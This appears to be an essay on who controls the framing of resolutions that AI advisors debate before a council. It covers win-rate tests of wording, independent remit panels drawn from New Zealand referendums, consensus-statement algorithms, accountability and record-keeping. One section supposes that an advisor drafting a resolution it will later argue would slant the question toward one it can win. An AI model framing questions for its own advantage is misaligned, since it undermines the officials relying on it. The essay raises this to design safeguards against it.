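The National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate 101* describes how teams at school tournaments argue for the resolution in one round and against it in the next. AI advisors can easily do this many times, which makes it possible to test the resolution. Suppose advisor A wins 80% of its debates when defending the reservoir and advisor B wins 60%. The reservoir side then wins 70% on average. A difference in skill between the advisors can't explain that, because each argued both sides equally often.

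A council shouldn't conclude from the win rate alone that this resolution is unbalanced, as a tournament organiser might, because the reservoir may win by being the better policy. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judge usually picked the same stance whoever argued for it, so many of those questions would have failed a requirement of even odds. A council that insisted on even odds would debate only questions on which the two sides had nearly equal cases.

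The test is more useful when it compares two descriptions of the same choice. If the reservoir wins 70% of debates on "build a reservoir" and 45% on "borrow to flood the upper valley", the 25-point gap must come from the wording, or from facts that only one version mentions. With about 60 debates on each wording, the council would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. It would need nearly 400 on each to have the same chance of detecting a gap between 55% and 45%. Only AI judges could hear that many, and they may react to wording differently from officials. The council could also compare a briefing that includes the demand forecast with one that omits it, to test how the choice of contested claims affects the result. This method can't detect a missing option, because two debates that both leave out higher prices could still produce the same result.

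### A separate body that sets the remit

The council could also take the whole job away from its staff and give it to an independent body. New Zealand's vote on MMP began this way, with a Royal Commission that the Labour government appointed in 1985. Nagel writes that most of the party's leaders wanted it to recommend only minor changes, but it recommended MMP and a referendum. Politicians in both main parties then tried to bury the report. A campaign group kept the idea alive until the 1990 election, when both parties promised a referendum. The commission was independent enough to propose an option its sponsors disliked, but it had no power to put that option to a vote.

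A later case divided the work differently. In 2014 New Zealand's cabinet agreed to hold two referendums on the national flag, according to the Library of Congress (2016). A panel chose four designs from more than 10,000 suggestions. The first ballot asked, "If the New Zealand flag changes, which flag would you prefer?" (New Zealand Electoral Commission, *2015 and 2016 Referendums on the New Zealand Flag Overview*). In the second referendum, voters chose the existing flag over the winning design.

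In 1992 voters said whether they wanted change and chose a replacement in the same vote, but the flag referendums left the question of change until the second vote. People who opposed any new flag could vote in the first round for whichever design they thought would lose later. The panel also didn't have the final say on the options. The Week's *New Zealand votes to keep its national flag in £12m referendum* reports that the prime minister let a fifth design, Red Peak, onto the ballot after 52,000 people signed a petition for it. In The Spinoff's *Insiders look back on the failed attempt to change New Zealand's flag*, one insider regrets not simply passing a law, while a panel member maintains that the process was ideal.

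In principle, a body that sets the remit can control the wording, the options and the contested claims, but both cases suggest that its real power depends on who decides whether and when the vote takes place. For the water debate, the council might ask a small panel of residents and engineers to write the resolution and the briefing, and commit in advance to either debating the result or explaining publicly why it won't.

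### Statements without a preset list

Some researchers want to do without a list of options. In the Habermas Machine, a language model writes candidate statements from people's opinions, and the people then criticise them and vote. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, agree that such methods can reduce organisers' power over the agenda. But they warn that the methods can give the model a new form of that power, because nobody can see which parts of people's opinions it emphasised.

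Their own method builds the statement a few words at a time. For each person, a language model given that person's opinion estimates how likely each possible continuation is as an expression of that view. In their example, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear. "Invest in clean energy" scores 0.7 for both. Continuing "with a diverse portfolio" scores 0.8 for the solar supporter and 0.9 for the nuclear supporter, and multiplying gives the whole sentence 0.56 and 0.63. "Go nuclear" scores 0.2 and 0.6. The method picks the statement whose lowest score is highest, which here is "Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio."

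In a test on three issues, statements from this kind of search fitted the least satisfied person better than statements from the Habermas Machine. This is a weak result because the test used the same measure of fit, from the same small model, that the search was designed to improve. In a separate check with 42 people's views on abortion, the model's scores only loosely matched people's own ratings of statements.

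The method also controls content in a hidden way, although no one intends it. A base model proposes possible next words, and the search considers only a few of them to save computing time. Blair and Larson prove that one such shortcut, which fixes words into blocks, can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case by removing exactly the statements that everyone would have liked. Somebody else still writes the issue itself, which in their example is "What is the future of energy?"

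Another worry for a council is that a statement everyone accepts may decide nothing. Ahmed, Brandt and Costa could all endorse "the city should secure its water supply fairly and affordably". Such a statement could still help before a debate by showing that members agree about the aim and differ only about the means. Blair and Larson themselves recommend treating the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

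### Resolutions written by the advisors

The council could instead let the AI advisors write the resolution. This might well widen the options, since models are good at proposing compromises. It would also shift the staff's power to frame the question to the advisors and, in part, to the companies that trained them.

An advisor that will later argue its case has a reason to write a question it can win. To counter this, the council could have one advisor write the resolution and the other choose which side to defend, as when one child cuts a cake and the other picks a slice. The writer then does best with an evenly matched question, so the rule discourages questions with clear answers. All three members prefer higher prices to delay, so an advisor that proposed "raise prices or delay" would expect its rival to choose higher prices and win. It would do better to propose a more evenly matched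 question, even if that question were less useful to the council.

It would be safer if the models that debate a resolution did not also write it. A model that takes no part in the debate could propose ten resolutions, and a person could choose one. The choice of drafting model would still matter, because models in the study by Carvão and colleagues gave quite different accounts of what the same policy was about. If the drafting model and both advisors come from one developer, an option that the developer's training made unlikely could be missing at every stage. A model update could also change the kind of question the council debates without anyone in the city deciding that it should. This doesn't show that models would write worse resolutions than staff, who also have blind spots and loyalties, but a council can question staff about what they left out.

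### The official, the staff and the vendor

If the water debate turns out to have omitted the best policy, three parties could be responsible.

| Party | What it chose | What it could explain | Who can demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who commissions the debate | to hold it, and to accept the resolution | the aims and the deadline | the council or the voters |
| Staff who draft the question | the wording, options and briefing | what they dropped and why | the official |
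| Vendor of the drafting system | the model, its instructions and its updates | how the system usually behaves | its customers, through a contract |

The official is the easiest to hold to account but may know the least. Staff know which options they dropped, but voters can't remove them, and in many governments they don't speak publicly about their advice. The vendor knows how the system works but doesn't know the city, and it probably can't explain why the system left higher prices out of a particular question.

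When each party did only part of the work, each can plausibly blame the others. The staff can say that they used the approved tool, the vendor that its terms require human review, and the official that the resolution arrived ready to debate. The simplest remedy is to make the official who adopts a resolution answer for it, whether a person or an AI drafted it. This is fair only if the official saw the alternatives, so staff should have to submit the rejected options along with the resolution. The vendor should have to keep its system's output and give notice when it updates the system.

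The British procedure for referendum questions has some of this structure. The regulator publishes its objections and Parliament decides, so anyone can see whether Parliament followed the advice. In New Zealand, the opponents of MMP also acted in public, because they used a law to tie the extra members to it. An instruction to a drafting model could have had the same effect without any public record.

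### Records of who chose what

To find out who removed higher prices from the debate, an investigator would need at least these records:

- the official's original request, in its own words
- every draft of the resolution, with the options dropped at each stage, the reason, and the name of whoever approved the change
- the prompts that staff gave to any AI system, its full answers, and the version of the model
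- the briefing, with a source for each claim that it put beyond dispute
- any objections to the question from the advisors or the public, and the replies

The model's full answers matter because a later rerun may not reproduce them. If the model listed prices and the staff deleted them, the omission probably came from the staff. If the model never mentioned prices, the omission probably came from the prompt or the model, and investigators could try the same prompt on other systems to see which is more likely.

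Recording votes on every pair of options also helps. The cycle in Bern is known only because the ballot asked voters to compare every pair. Under the amendment procedure, the canton would have kept its old pay system, and no one could have shown that a majority preferred parliament's reform. Three council members could compare all six pairs of their four options in a minute.

The public can sometimes see a politician's prompts. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist published exchanges with ChatGPT that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had as a minister. It had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. Among other things, Kyle asked why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI. He assumed that they were slow, and ChatGPT answered with a list of reasons. If a policy paper later used those reasons, someone who read only the paper would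 not know that the assumption came from the minister's prompt.

The release is a useful example, but it doesn't bind other departments, because a department's decision to release records is not a ruling by a court or tribunal. The Act also exempts information about the formulation of government policy unless the public interest favours disclosure, and a draft resolution could well fall under that exemption. Requests also cover only the records officials have kept. A council that wants its debates open to scrutiny shouldn't rely on journalists' requests. It could publish the drafting record with the verdict, when disclosure can no longer influence the debate.

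### Can the official judge the question?

Officials may soon get advice on water, health or energy that they can't check, even with two advisors criticising each other. One response is that they can still judge the question. A manager who can't follow a hydrological model can see that "build a reservoir" leaves out the upper valley, or that nobody has mentioned poor households. Ordinary voters didn't need to understand trade policy to notice in 2015 that the EU referendum question named only one outcome.

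This argument works best for aims and values. Whether fairness should count is a question for the official and the voters, however expert the advisors are. The argument also works for some of the wording, though Sheffer and colleagues found politicians at least as prone to framing effects as anyone else. Officials could compensate by asking for two opposite versions of every resolution.

A city manager can't easily tell what a question leaves out. To notice that the city could buy water from its neighbour, the manager has to know that the neighbour has water to sell. False assumptions are just as hard to spot, because a question about how to meet a forecast rise in demand sounds reasonable to anyone who can't check the forecast. A question's structure can also mislead. A resolution with seven conditions and four rounds of argument looks thorough, and only someone who had studied debate theory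 would see that it favours the side arguing for "no". In all these cases, judging the question requires some of the same expertise as judging the answer.

Officials may also depend on AI systems for their view of the problem before they see a resolution. A manager who has read an AI summary of 50,000 letters will compare the resolution with that summary. If both leave out leaking pipes, the resolution will seem complete.

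Researchers could measure how well officials judge questions. They could give officials several resolutions with short briefings and count how many notice the flawed ones, which would omit the option experts consider best or rest on a false claim. Some officials could work alone, some could ask an AI advisor what the question leaves out, and some could talk to a person who opposes the project. If officials working alone rarely noticed the flaws, a council would need someone else to review its questions, even if its officials read them carefully.
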